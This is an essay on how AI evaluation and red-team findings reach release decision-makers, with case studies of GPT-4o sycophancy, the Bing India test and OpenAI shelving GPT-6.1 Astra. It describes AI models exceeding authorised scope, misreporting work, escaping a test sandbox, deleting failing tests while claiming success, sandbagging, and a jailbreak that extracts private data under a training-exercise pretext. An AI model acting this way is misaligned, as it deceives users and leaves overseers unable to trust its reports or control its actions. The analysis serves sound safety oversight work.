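# Delivering AI evaluation and red-team findings to people who decide on deployment under time pressure

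## From a test result to a release decision

Before releasing an AI model, its developer tests what the model can do and tries to make it misbehave. A small group, usually executives or members of a senior committee and occasionally government officials, then decides whether and how to release it. Few of them run tests themselves, so they rely on testers and intermediaries to tell them about the model's dangers, often within days of a planned launch. Informing them well depends on writing and organisation as much as on measurement.

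### Basic terms

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, with a stated method of scoring. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Developers use benchmarks to see, for instance, how well a model handles practical biology research. Other kinds need human participants, such as an uplift study, in which researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that most such measures are proxies. Because evaluators can't stage a biological attack to see whether a model helps, they measure something related, such as how long it takes to write a plan.

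In *red teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the developer finds its weaknesses before others do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Red teamers got past its defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system.

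A *raw result* is test output that no one has interpreted yet, such as a record of every command a model typed while attacking a practice server, or the pass or fail mark at the end. A *finding* is a claim about the system that a tester draws from raw results. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who probed its model. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?* reports the company's conclusion that models of the time could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, though in most areas not often. That conclusion is a finding, whereas one alarming answer in a transcript is still a raw result. Anthropic also noted that a single worrying output does not by itself give anyone the means to do harm.

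A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the chance or the harm of misuse or misbehaviour, such as a second program that screens requests and blocks those about weapons. OpenAI gave 41 outside experts early versions of GPT-4, then versions with safeguards still in development. Their findings about an early version did not necessarily apply to the version released to the public. Ahmad and colleagues warn that an update can make a result obsolete, because the newer model may be more capable or better protected.

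### The decisions, and who makes them

Findings can affect whether a company releases a model, delays it, restricts who can use it, adds safeguards first, uses it internally, keeps training it, or withdraws it after release.

The easiest way to support a release is to compare the new model with one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, testers may need to do little more, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the public report that the company issued with the model, argues in this way that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. If comparison does not settle the matter, testers look for bottlenecks, which are skills that amateurs lack and would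 need to do serious harm, such as laboratory technique. If the model seems to remove all the bottlenecks, testers may simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model's help.

Developers can respond to a worrying finding in several ways. A developer that catches its model lying, or doing things nobody assigned to it, might postpone the release or only disclose the behaviour, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. If the model is very good at hacking, the developer might make it refuse certain tasks for the general public. A middle course is to restrict access while testing continues, either by sharing the model with red teamers and trusted partners or by limiting how many requests each user can send.

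Decisions about internal use and continued training come before release, and outsiders rarely see them. They matter because a model can act on its own in unexpected ways inside the company, and someone can steal it during training. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that when early tests show a sudden jump in ability, a developer may tighten security for the rest of the training run or limit access to essential staff until safeguards are in place.

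Withdrawal comes last, and its value depends on how the company released the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Even when withdrawal is possible, it helps mainly with harms that build up gradually and much less with sudden ones.

Most large developers have written down in advance some of the results that should trigger action. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in a company's policy, at which stronger protections are required. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) compares companies' thresholds for cyber attacks. Amazon's concerns "material uplift" that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation. Other companies write "significant" or "meaningful" instead of "material".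 Thresholds narrow the question for the person deciding, but the Forum concedes that nobody has defined these words precisely, so developers still have to judge how much help is too much.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes designated decision-makers by their qualifications and gives no job title. They typically have authority to approve or reject deployment or further training, answer for the outcome, have the standing to balance competing priorities, and formally accept whatever risk remains. In practice, this suggests people at the top of the company. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, for example, the chief executive and one designated officer made the final determination. People at lower levels make smaller choices. According to the Forum, when Microsoft red-teamed Bing Chat, its first product built on GPT-4, the testers took their results each week to the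 teams responsible for measurement and for fixes, which used them to plan their next steps.

Everyone except the decision-makers has an advisory role. At most developers, the people who test a model work separately from those who build it. Some companies also have reviewers who check the testers' methods and challenge their assumptions, and some hire outside specialists. Independent evaluators can publish their findings and object to a release, but they can't veto it. NPR found no law that requires developers to submit their models to them.

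The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons for keeping testers and decision-makers apart. Testers can judge safety without direct pressure from a project deadline, and a named decision-maker keeps responsibility from being spread across several teams. Both are good reasons, but the separation means that the people who act on the results are not the ones who understand them best, so somebody has to explain the results to them. The Forum's account also calls for some caution, because it comes from the industry and much of it concerns what developers "may choose" to do. It describes possible practices more than what any one company did.

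### One finding, followed through

When OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4o, a model that can converse in speech, the model began imitating the user's voice in some test conversations without anyone asking it to. Part of the path from this finding to the release decision is public.

The path from a test result to a release decision begins with the transcript, a complete recording that includes much of no interest. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to keep full logs together with the model version and settings, because without those details nobody may be able to interpret the logs later. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

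The tester then makes a claim. Ahmad and colleagues describe the usual procedure at OpenAI, in which a red teamer records the exchange, the category of problem, a risk level (such as low, medium or high) and how they chose that level. This is the first judgement in the chain. It is also the first step that discards a lot of information, since the record leaves out most of the hours in which the model behaved normally.

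In a benchmark, software or a second language model grades the answers, and the tester then works out what the total score means. With the voice problem, people noticed something strange first, and OpenAI then used their data to build evaluations that detect when the model's voice departs from its preset ones. A score like this shows how often the problem occurs, which no single recording can, but it leaves out details that can matter. The International Network calls summary statistics insufficient on their own, because an average can conceal a model that misread the instructions or cheated on the task. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are also only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US standards agency.

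Next, somebody has to classify the problem. After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI staff sort the examples by whether an existing policy covers them; if none does, they decide whether to write a new one or change the behaviour they want from the model. The voice imitation could help with fraud and impersonation, but it was also a product fault, since the assistant was supposed to keep to its preset voices. The classification can affect how far up a company a finding goes. A fault goes to engineers, while a fraud risk may go to whoever approves the launch.

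Ahmad and colleagues describe the tester's record and the eventual safeguard, but not the internal documents written in between. In general industry practice, the assessment team writes a report, and methodology reviewers, where a company has them, ask whether a different approach would have led to a different conclusion. The report adds context that the tester may have lacked: how earlier models behaved, how uncertain the figures are, and what a criminal would need besides the model. It leaves out most individual transcripts. For the voice problem, a useful report would have had to cover how often the imitation occurred, whether a user could provoke it on purpose, and how reliably the new check caught it.

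There is surprisingly little published guidance on this step. The International Network explicitly excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, so an evaluator who follows all its advice will have sound, well-labelled logs but no instruction on what to tell an executive about them.

In a recommendation, the report's author proposes what the company should do. They might propose releasing the model with the voice check switched on, or holding back speech altogether. Test results alone cannot settle this, because the choice also depends on how much harm a delay would do and how much risk the company will accept. The author may leave out options they have already rejected, without the reader knowing that those options existed.

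A release decision reduces a long argument about probabilities to yes, no, or yes with conditions, and gives that answer authority. In February 2026, Anthropic stated in one sentence that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, then added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI built protections against the imitation, released the model, and described the problem in the system card.

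The voice finding got all the way from testers to the release decision, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from it. Outsiders can trace it because OpenAI chose to write about it. They would have no such record of a finding that stalled with a reviewer. Most findings also do not go from tester to executive in a single pass. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before any decision on release. In such a cycle, engineers may deal with a problem before anyone senior hears of it.

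### The system card and the internal report

A system card is usually a company's public record of its decision to release a model, not the document that persuaded the company to release it. The dates in the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest this. On February 10, days after the card first appeared, Anthropic corrected a benchmark score by a tenth of a percentage point and added links to a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it had published that same day. A reader who had only the original card did not have the report's fuller argument about sabotage.

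A system card also has to serve customers, researchers, journalists and regulators, so it grows longer. The one for Claude Opus 4.8 ran to 244 pages, according to the commentary *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), and included a mathematics olympiad score alongside the safety results. An executive with a day to decide needs a much narrower report, and sometimes a more candid one. An internal report can include details the company would never publish, such as the name of a partner organisation or the steps of an attack.

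System cards also tend to give conclusions and put the reasoning elsewhere. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and referred readers to its August 2026 risk report for the explanation. A *risk report* is a developer's overall account of the risks its models pose and its reasons for proceeding. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the report must include the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. That is much closer to the question a decision-maker faces, but the public version is redacted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on the company's own word.

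An outsider usually cannot tell from a published system card which findings reached the decision-maker, how strongly the testers put them, or what other options were considered. This does not make system cards misleading. A card may share much of its evidence with the internal report, and an executive can read a draft of the card before deciding.

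## What it means for a finding to reach the people who decide

After an AI product goes wrong, someone usually claims that the warning never reached the people in charge. This can mean that no tester noticed the problem, or that one did and told nobody senior. It can also mean that an executive read the warning and misunderstood it, or understood it and released the product anyway. These failures need different remedies, and a company that confuses them can spend its effort on the wrong one.

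We can divide success into five conditions. Testers have to find the problem. Someone has to send the finding to a person with authority over the release. That person has to understand it, take it seriously, and then either act on it or knowingly override it.

### How each condition can fail

Suppose a company is about to release a coding assistant. When the assistant can't fix a program, it sometimes deletes the automated tests that expose the fault and tells the user that the program works.

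The testers may not discover that an assistant deletes failing checks. If their evaluation only records whether every remaining check passes, that assistant gets full marks. Better writing can't help when the testers have no finding to report, so the company needs a different test or someone who reads the transcripts. Models can also detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they would with real users. The commentator thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra, released that September.

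However well written, a finding won't reach the people who decide if a tester records it in a tracking system that no executive opens, or if a manager classes it as an engineering fault and leaves it out of the launch report. The remedy is a rule about which findings must be escalated, to whom and by when, along with a way to bypass a manager who holds one back.

An executive who understands a finding can describe what will happen to a customer after release, roughly how often, and how sure the testers are. A vice-president who reads "check deletion on 4% of agentic tasks" as a score of 96% has not understood it. Writing and explanation matter most at this stage. One remedy is an *analysed product*, a document that sets out what findings mean for a particular decision, how confident the testers are, what the limits of the findings are, and what options are available. Another is a *liaison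 role*, held by someone who takes decision-makers' questions to testers, brings findings back, and explains both.

An executive can also understand the habit and still give it too little weight. Perhaps the testers raised several false alarms earlier in the year, or the only evidence for the habit is anecdotes, which are being weighed against a numerical sales forecast. Giving a finding its due weight means judging it by how bad the harm would be and how good the evidence is, so some findings should count for little. Explaining the habit again probably won't help. It would help more to agree, before the results come in, on what evidence will stop a launch, as companies already do with capability thresholds for dangerous abilities.

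Finally, the executive may take the finding seriously and ask for a fix, but the assistant may still launch without it because nobody was responsible for making it. The remedy is to name someone responsible for the fix and to check just before launch that it is in place.

Knowingly overriding a finding also satisfies the last condition. If the executive understands that the assistant will sometimes lie about its work, decides it is useful enough to release anyway, and can give reasons, communication has succeeded, even if the decision is terrible. Releasing the assistant without understanding the problem doesn't count as overriding the finding.

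An outsider can't tell these two executives apart without a record of their reasons, because in both cases the company had a warning and released the product. The conditions also aren't always met in order. An executive might delay a launch because a trusted tester seems uneasy, before anyone understands why.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to please the user at the expense of being honest or useful. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version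 of the model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement on the update, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

A few days later, OpenAI published a fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually specific about what the company knew before the launch.

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update. Its offline evaluations, which run on fixed datasets without live users, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Experienced model designers also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version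 and comparing their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's.

The offline evaluations of GPT-4o generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off". Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy either. OpenAI researchers were working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

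The company then had to choose between good numbers and a vague feeling among experts. It launched because of positive signals from users, and now says this was "the wrong call".

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and the A/B test outweigh the vibe checks. On this reading, the people deciding received the testers' finding but gave it too little weight. OpenAI largely agrees, writing that it should have paid closer attention.

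I̶t is only part of the explanation, though.

 

The testers noticed that something seemed wrong with the model but did not identify the problem as sycophancy, so they had no finding about sycophancy to deliver. The people deciding did hear that the model seemed "slightly off", but they could not judge from that how bad the problem was or what it would do to users. OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If that happens before every update, ignoring the testers in April was a more reasonable mistake than it now looks.

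OpenAI also seems to have misread its strongest evidence, a favourable A/B test. People tend to like a sycophantic model, at least for a while, so this is roughly the result such a model would produce. Training had made the problem worse. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model's responses, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test then drew on the same kind of ratings. Somebody needed to point out that user approval could not rule out sycophancy.

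Most of the remedies OpenAI announced concern finding problems and giving them weight. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, to let some users try models early, and to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The list does not cover what should happen when an expert has a vague worry. A day spent trying to turn the testers' "slightly off" into a specific complaint might have been the easiest remedy, although nobody can know whether they would have found the right one.

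### The Bing test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board to review new models before public release. Kevin Roose's New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) brought the test to wide attention. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that, from what colleagues had told him, Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval.

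Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had mixed results from an early version of what became GPT-4 into small tests, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

OpenAI's own board of directors, a separate body with authority over the company, apparently learned of this by accident. Keach Hagey describes the episode in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), a Wall Street Journal excerpt from her book on Altman, the chief executive. An OpenAI employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned that Microsoft had skipped the review, which nobody had raised in the meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors around that time that the joint safety board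 had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

Toner made a broader complaint on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board after she left, replied that an independent review had found that the previous board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or security. That finding is about why the directors fired him in 2023 and does not settle what they knew about Bing in 2022.

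If these accounts are right, there were two failures to send: the safety board did not get the model to review, and the directors were not told that the review had not happened. The missing message, "Microsoft has started testing without approval", was much simpler than a test result and needed no chart or explanation of uncertainty. Better-written reports would not have helped, but a rule that no test may start before the safety board signs off, with a duty to tell the directors about any breach, might have.

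Kokotajlo also said that the safety board eventually learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout. If so, this was a different failure, because the board had the information and either gave it too little weight or weighed it and decided to go ahead. Shaw said that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023, and the public accounts do not resolve the disagreement.

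### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Scope matters for a model that works as an agent, taking actions on a computer with little supervision. For instance, an agent with permission to read a database should not change it without asking.

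OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on September 28 that it would not. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it tells users about the work it has done.

The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and other outlets passed on further details from its report. According to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name. Rai (2026) adds in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to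 exceed its authorised task without checking back for instructions.

Jain described the new model's worse performance as part of a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but some obstacles are deliberate, such as a permission the user chose not to grant.

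On the public evidence, all five conditions held here. Testers found the problem, and the finding reached people who could stop the release. Jain's explanation shows a good grasp of what the finding meant, including the benefit OpenAI would give up. The company then acted, a day before its annual developer conference. OpenAI has not said who made the decision or what document they had, so the case is not evidence that any particular kind of report worked.

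The circumstances also made this finding easy to deliver. The testers could show that the model did worse than a version already on sale. OpenAI's leaders had also just seen what happens when agents exceed their scope. That summer, models in testing had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and days before the announcement OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed two US government websites. The same warning might have been less well received a year earlier, before the company had experienced this type of failure.

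On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the passages thezvi quotes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The card also has a section titled "Blocker Deception", apparently about the same problem. OpenAI had therefore shelved one model partly because of how it reported its work to users, then released another seven weeks later with a known weakness in the same area.

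The two decisions may well be consistent. The weakness could be milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, and the earlier model's trouble with scope could have been the deciding factor. OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. But it did not name the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, so outsiders can't compare the models on them. OpenAI knew about the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra and published it, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the release.

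### Would better delivery lead to better decisions?

Efforts to improve reports and briefings for executives rest on an argument with three premises:

1. Leaders lack information that their testers have.
2. They would understand it if someone presented it well.
3. Once they understood it, they would act on it.

If all three are true, better delivery should lead to better release decisions. The argument also depends on the findings being correct, because a persuasive report of a mistaken finding makes a decision worse.

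Leaders sometimes lack information that other people in the company have, and OpenAI's directors in 2022 are one of the clearest public examples. The GPT-4o case is a poor example, because the people who approved that launch knew the testers were uneasy. They did not know that the model was sycophantic, and by OpenAI's account no tester had told them that. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the leaders seem to have had the information they needed.

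It is harder to check whether leaders would understand a well-presented finding, because none of these cases shows the same people receiving the same finding presented badly and then well. Their understanding probably depends a lot on whether the testers agree. "Worse than the last version on two safety tests" is easy to grasp, but the biological results for GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi summarises them, conflict. OpenAI's tests showed very little change from GPT-6 Astra. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of improvements and declines. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. A good report could explain this disagreement to an executive, who would still have to decide without knowing who was right.

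The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that leaders will act on a finding they understand, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears because OpenAI gave up fairly little by acting. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports a gap of nearly two months before the replacement. A finding that threatened a company's only competitive product, or that had no obvious fix, would be a much harder test of whether leaders will act.

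The most serious objection to this argument is that commercial incentives drive releases far more than ignorance of the risks does. Leaders who already know the risks will not change course because someone describes them more clearly. There is plenty of commercial pressure. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as locked in a heated battle for business customers. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This does not prove that the timing was commercial, but any executive in that position would care about a delay.

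Incentives do not explain every case equally well. If they explained everything, OpenAI would presumably have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Shelving it may also have been good business, since an agent that misreports its work is a bad product and another incident would have been expensive after that summer. Even so, the finding mattered, because without it the leaders would not have known that this model was the one likely to embarrass them. When the safer choice is also the more profitable one, informing decision-makers better works even if they are entirely selfish.

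The GPT-4o case also counts against the objection. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and already had a working version in place, so it would have lost little by holding the update back. The launch looks more like a misjudgement than a calculated risk.

Incentives may have more effect before anyone drafts a report than after. They can influence which tests a company builds, which results can block a launch, and how long testers get before the launch date. In April 2025 OpenAI measured whether users liked an update to its chatbot but did not measure whether the update was sycophantic. A company that sells a chatbot has an obvious business reason to measure whether users like it. People tend to measure what they already care about, so this can happen without bad faith. Leaders may then be sincerely unaware of a problem, partly because of the incentives, and a better briefing comes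 too late to help.

People who want findings delivered better can still argue that a clear written warning can be worth writing even for a reader who has already decided to ignore it, because it makes that reader accountable. An executive who releases a model after reading "this agent misreports its work in one task out of ten" cannot later claim not to have known. Directors, regulators, courts or journalists can ask for the reasons, and expecting those questions should make the executive more careful, whatever the commercial pressure.

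The Bing episode offers some support for keeping a record. Toner could discover that the safety board had approved one enhancement, not three, because she could check what the directors had heard against a record. The GPT-4o case shows that a warning has to be specific. Nobody can hold an executive to account for ignoring a warning as vague as "slightly off", because a reasonable person could read it and still launch.

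Accountability also requires that someone other than the executive can read the warning and act on it, which a record alone does not ensure. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The directors' formal power to overrule him gave them less control than they had expected.

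Written warnings can also make people less candid. Testers who expect a lawyer to read their warnings may hedge them until they are meaningless, or warn about everything to protect themselves, and executives may prefer to hear bad news by phone. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring the decision-maker to respond to the warning in the same document. The tester is then not the only person on record, and a later reader can see whether the executive understood the finding before setting it aside.

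## Why raw test results do not suit a busy decision-maker

An executive can do little with a comment like "slightly off". Handing over everything the testers recorded instead leaves the interpretation to the person with the least time for it and often the least training. Test output describes what a model did under particular conditions, but the executive wants to know what will happen to customers. Predicting that from the output takes several judgements that the output does not contain.

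### An invented example

In this fictional example, a developer has built an assistant for office staff that can look up and edit customer records. Before releasing it, the developer wants to know how easily someone could trick it into revealing private data, and whether it does anything unsafe during ordinary work. All the product's numbers are also fictional.

Software first sends the assistant 2,000 attacks, and 24 of them extract private data. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts to produce forbidden behaviour that succeed under stated test conditions, which here is 1.2%. Another 2,000 attacks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count, so the testers also calculate a 95% interval. If they repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

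Next, an expert spends a few days testing the assistant. She finds that it gives her real records if she first asks it to help write a training exercise about data leaks. This works in 18 of 20 attempts.

Finally, the testers give the assistant 60 ordinary office tasks and watch for unsafe actions, such as deleting a record without permission, but see none.

| Test | Result | Observed rate | 95% limits |
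|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | 24 successes in 2,000 | 1.2% | about 0.8% to 1.8% |
| Expert's method | 18 successes in 20 | 90% | about 70% to 97% |
| Office tasks | 0 unsafe actions in 60 | 0% | up to about 4.9% |

Someone preparing a slide might add the two sets of attacks together, which gives 42 successes in 2,020 attempts, or 2.1%. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader couldn't tell from it that one method works nine times out of ten. The pooled figure also depends on how many automated attacks the company happened to run. If it had run 20,000 at the same success rate, the figure would fall to 1.3%, although the assistant would be just as easy to trick. A real attacker who learns the expert's method will use it and has no reason to try the 2,000 automated attacks.

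Averages are a poor guide when a rare failure is serious enough to decide whether to deploy. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) argue that rare but damaging failures might be enough to block a launch even when average quality improves. Their paper, *From More to Better*, grew out of a roundtable of researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Somebody has to report such failures separately, because the average can improve while the worst case gets worse.

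The 60 clean runs, which look like the best news in the table, are also the easiest result to read too much into. If the assistant does something unsafe in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of 60 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%, so the testers can't rule out any lower rate with 95% confidence. At 4.9%, a million runs like those tested would include about 49,000 with an unsafe action.

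The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 60 runs are too few to tell. An assistant that did something unsafe once in every 50 runs would pass this test about 30% of the time. To bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 runs without a single failure. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this problem in a 1983 *JAMA* article, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", which Chou and colleagues cite.

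Even the intervals cover only one kind of uncertainty, the chance variation that comes from making a limited number of attempts. They also assume that the attempts are independent. If the software produced its 2,000 attacks by rewording 40 basic ideas, the test provides much less evidence than 2,000 independent attacks would, and the intervals are too narrow. The testers may also have worked on a *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved during training, that differs from the version the company releases. After release, attackers will invent methods that nobody tried during testing.

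Ordinary users will do unexpected things too. Chou and colleagues describe how a two-week experiment on a coding agent might cover routine debugging but not the code migrations that users later give it. Statisticians can adjust the weights if the experiment included too much of one task and too little of another, but not if a task never appeared, however much data they have on the others. An executive who takes "0.8% to 1.8%" as the range of what could happen after release has therefore misunderstood the figure, which includes nothing that would correct the mistake.

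### Volume and missing context

Reading the 2,000 attack transcripts at three minutes each would take 100 hours. An executive who opened ten at random would have almost a 90% chance of seeing only failed attacks, and might well conclude that the assistant is safe.

Researchers often can't read every result either. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 20,812 usable attacks and responses, too many to review by hand. They had a language model grade each response on a 10-point scale and counted any grade of 6 or more as a successful attack. This makes the volume manageable, but a response that barely qualifies adds as much to the total as an extremely harmful one. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting rate combines harms of different severity.

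Adding tests does not necessarily help. Chou and colleagues point out that each new evaluation makes the results harder to interpret as a whole, and they want every evaluation to have a clear role in a decision. A test of one debugging task, for example, can help developers fix a weakness, but whether that weakness should stop a release depends on how often users will encounter it and how serious the consequences are. These are the views of experienced practitioners, who offer no measurements of how decision-makers cope with many metrics. They disagreed about how to control the number of tests. Some focused on better infrastructure, while others wanted to measure how each test relates to goals such as long-term user retention and revenue. The second idea looks risky for safety tests, because users may keep returning to a chatbot that flatters them.

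A decision-maker who receives a single number has the opposite problem. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, complain that a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" seldom comes with an explanation of what it is 11% of, for whom, or under which conditions. The 1.2% in the example has the same defect. It is a rate per attempt, and attackers can usually try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has about a 70% chance of getting private data at least once. The 24 successes might also all come from a batch of 100 attacks in one language, in which case the rate is 24% in that language and zero in the others.

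Schwartz and Waters go further, arguing that too little technical detail is rarely the problem for decision-makers, and that highly technical output with little context can make them less sure what to do. They make this argument in a paper introducing FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, which aims to study how people use AI systems in realistic settings. The paper cites two others in support, both based on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people remember and use information.

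The theory distinguishes the verbatim form of a message, its exact words and numbers, from its gist, which is what it means to the reader. In the invented example, "18 of 20 attempts succeeded" is verbatim, and the gist might be "anyone who learns this trick can get our customers' data". *How Reasoning, Judgment, and Decision Making are Colored by Gist-based Intuition* (Corbin, Reyna and colleagues, 2015) explains that the theory predicts people will rely more on gist as they gain experience and expertise. That fits a senior executive who wants the meaning and has no patience for the table. But according to the same paper, many biases in judgement grow with this reliance, so the prediction is not a reason to trust whatever gist an executive forms.

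The second paper, *A scientific theory of gist communication and misinformation resistance* (Reyna, 2021), presents a framework for how misinformation affects decisions. Neither paper is a study of executives reading AI test results. They make the claim plausible but don't show that a more technical safety report leaves its reader more confused.

Other work on the theory gives some indirect support. Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, contrasts it with traditional approaches in which good decisions depend mainly on how much information people have and how precise it is. George Washington University's *Explaining the Gist of Why Misinformation Is False* reports a test of messages meant to stop people sharing false claims. A short explanation of why a claim was false worked better than a bare "This is false" or a long list of facts. *Impact of gist intervention on automated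 system interpretability and user decision making* cites Cozmuta and colleagues' study of medical risk charts, in which patients were most likely to take a new medicine when the charts explained the gist of the risks and benefits. These results need some caution, because persuading people to take a medicine or not to share a post is different from helping them judge a risk.

Intelligence work offers the closest comparison. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, notes that policymakers often have strategic expertise but lack the subject knowledge to interpret an analysis correctly. One example in the paper is the 2002 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, which the Senate criticised for failing to "explain the details of the reporting". Its readers got too little explanation of the underlying detail, so cutting detail would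 not have helped them.

The safest reading of the FRAME argument is that numbers without context confuse people. The paper gives much less reason to think detail is harmful when someone explains it. Schwartz and Waters also have a stake in the argument, because FRAME offers "decision-ready" evidence to sponsors through paid tiers, although it says sponsors have no control over its methods or publications.

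### No agreed standard for a bad score

A reader who understands exactly how the testers arrived at 1.2% may still not know whether it is good. A company has to decide separately what level is acceptable, and it can easily choose what to measure without doing so.

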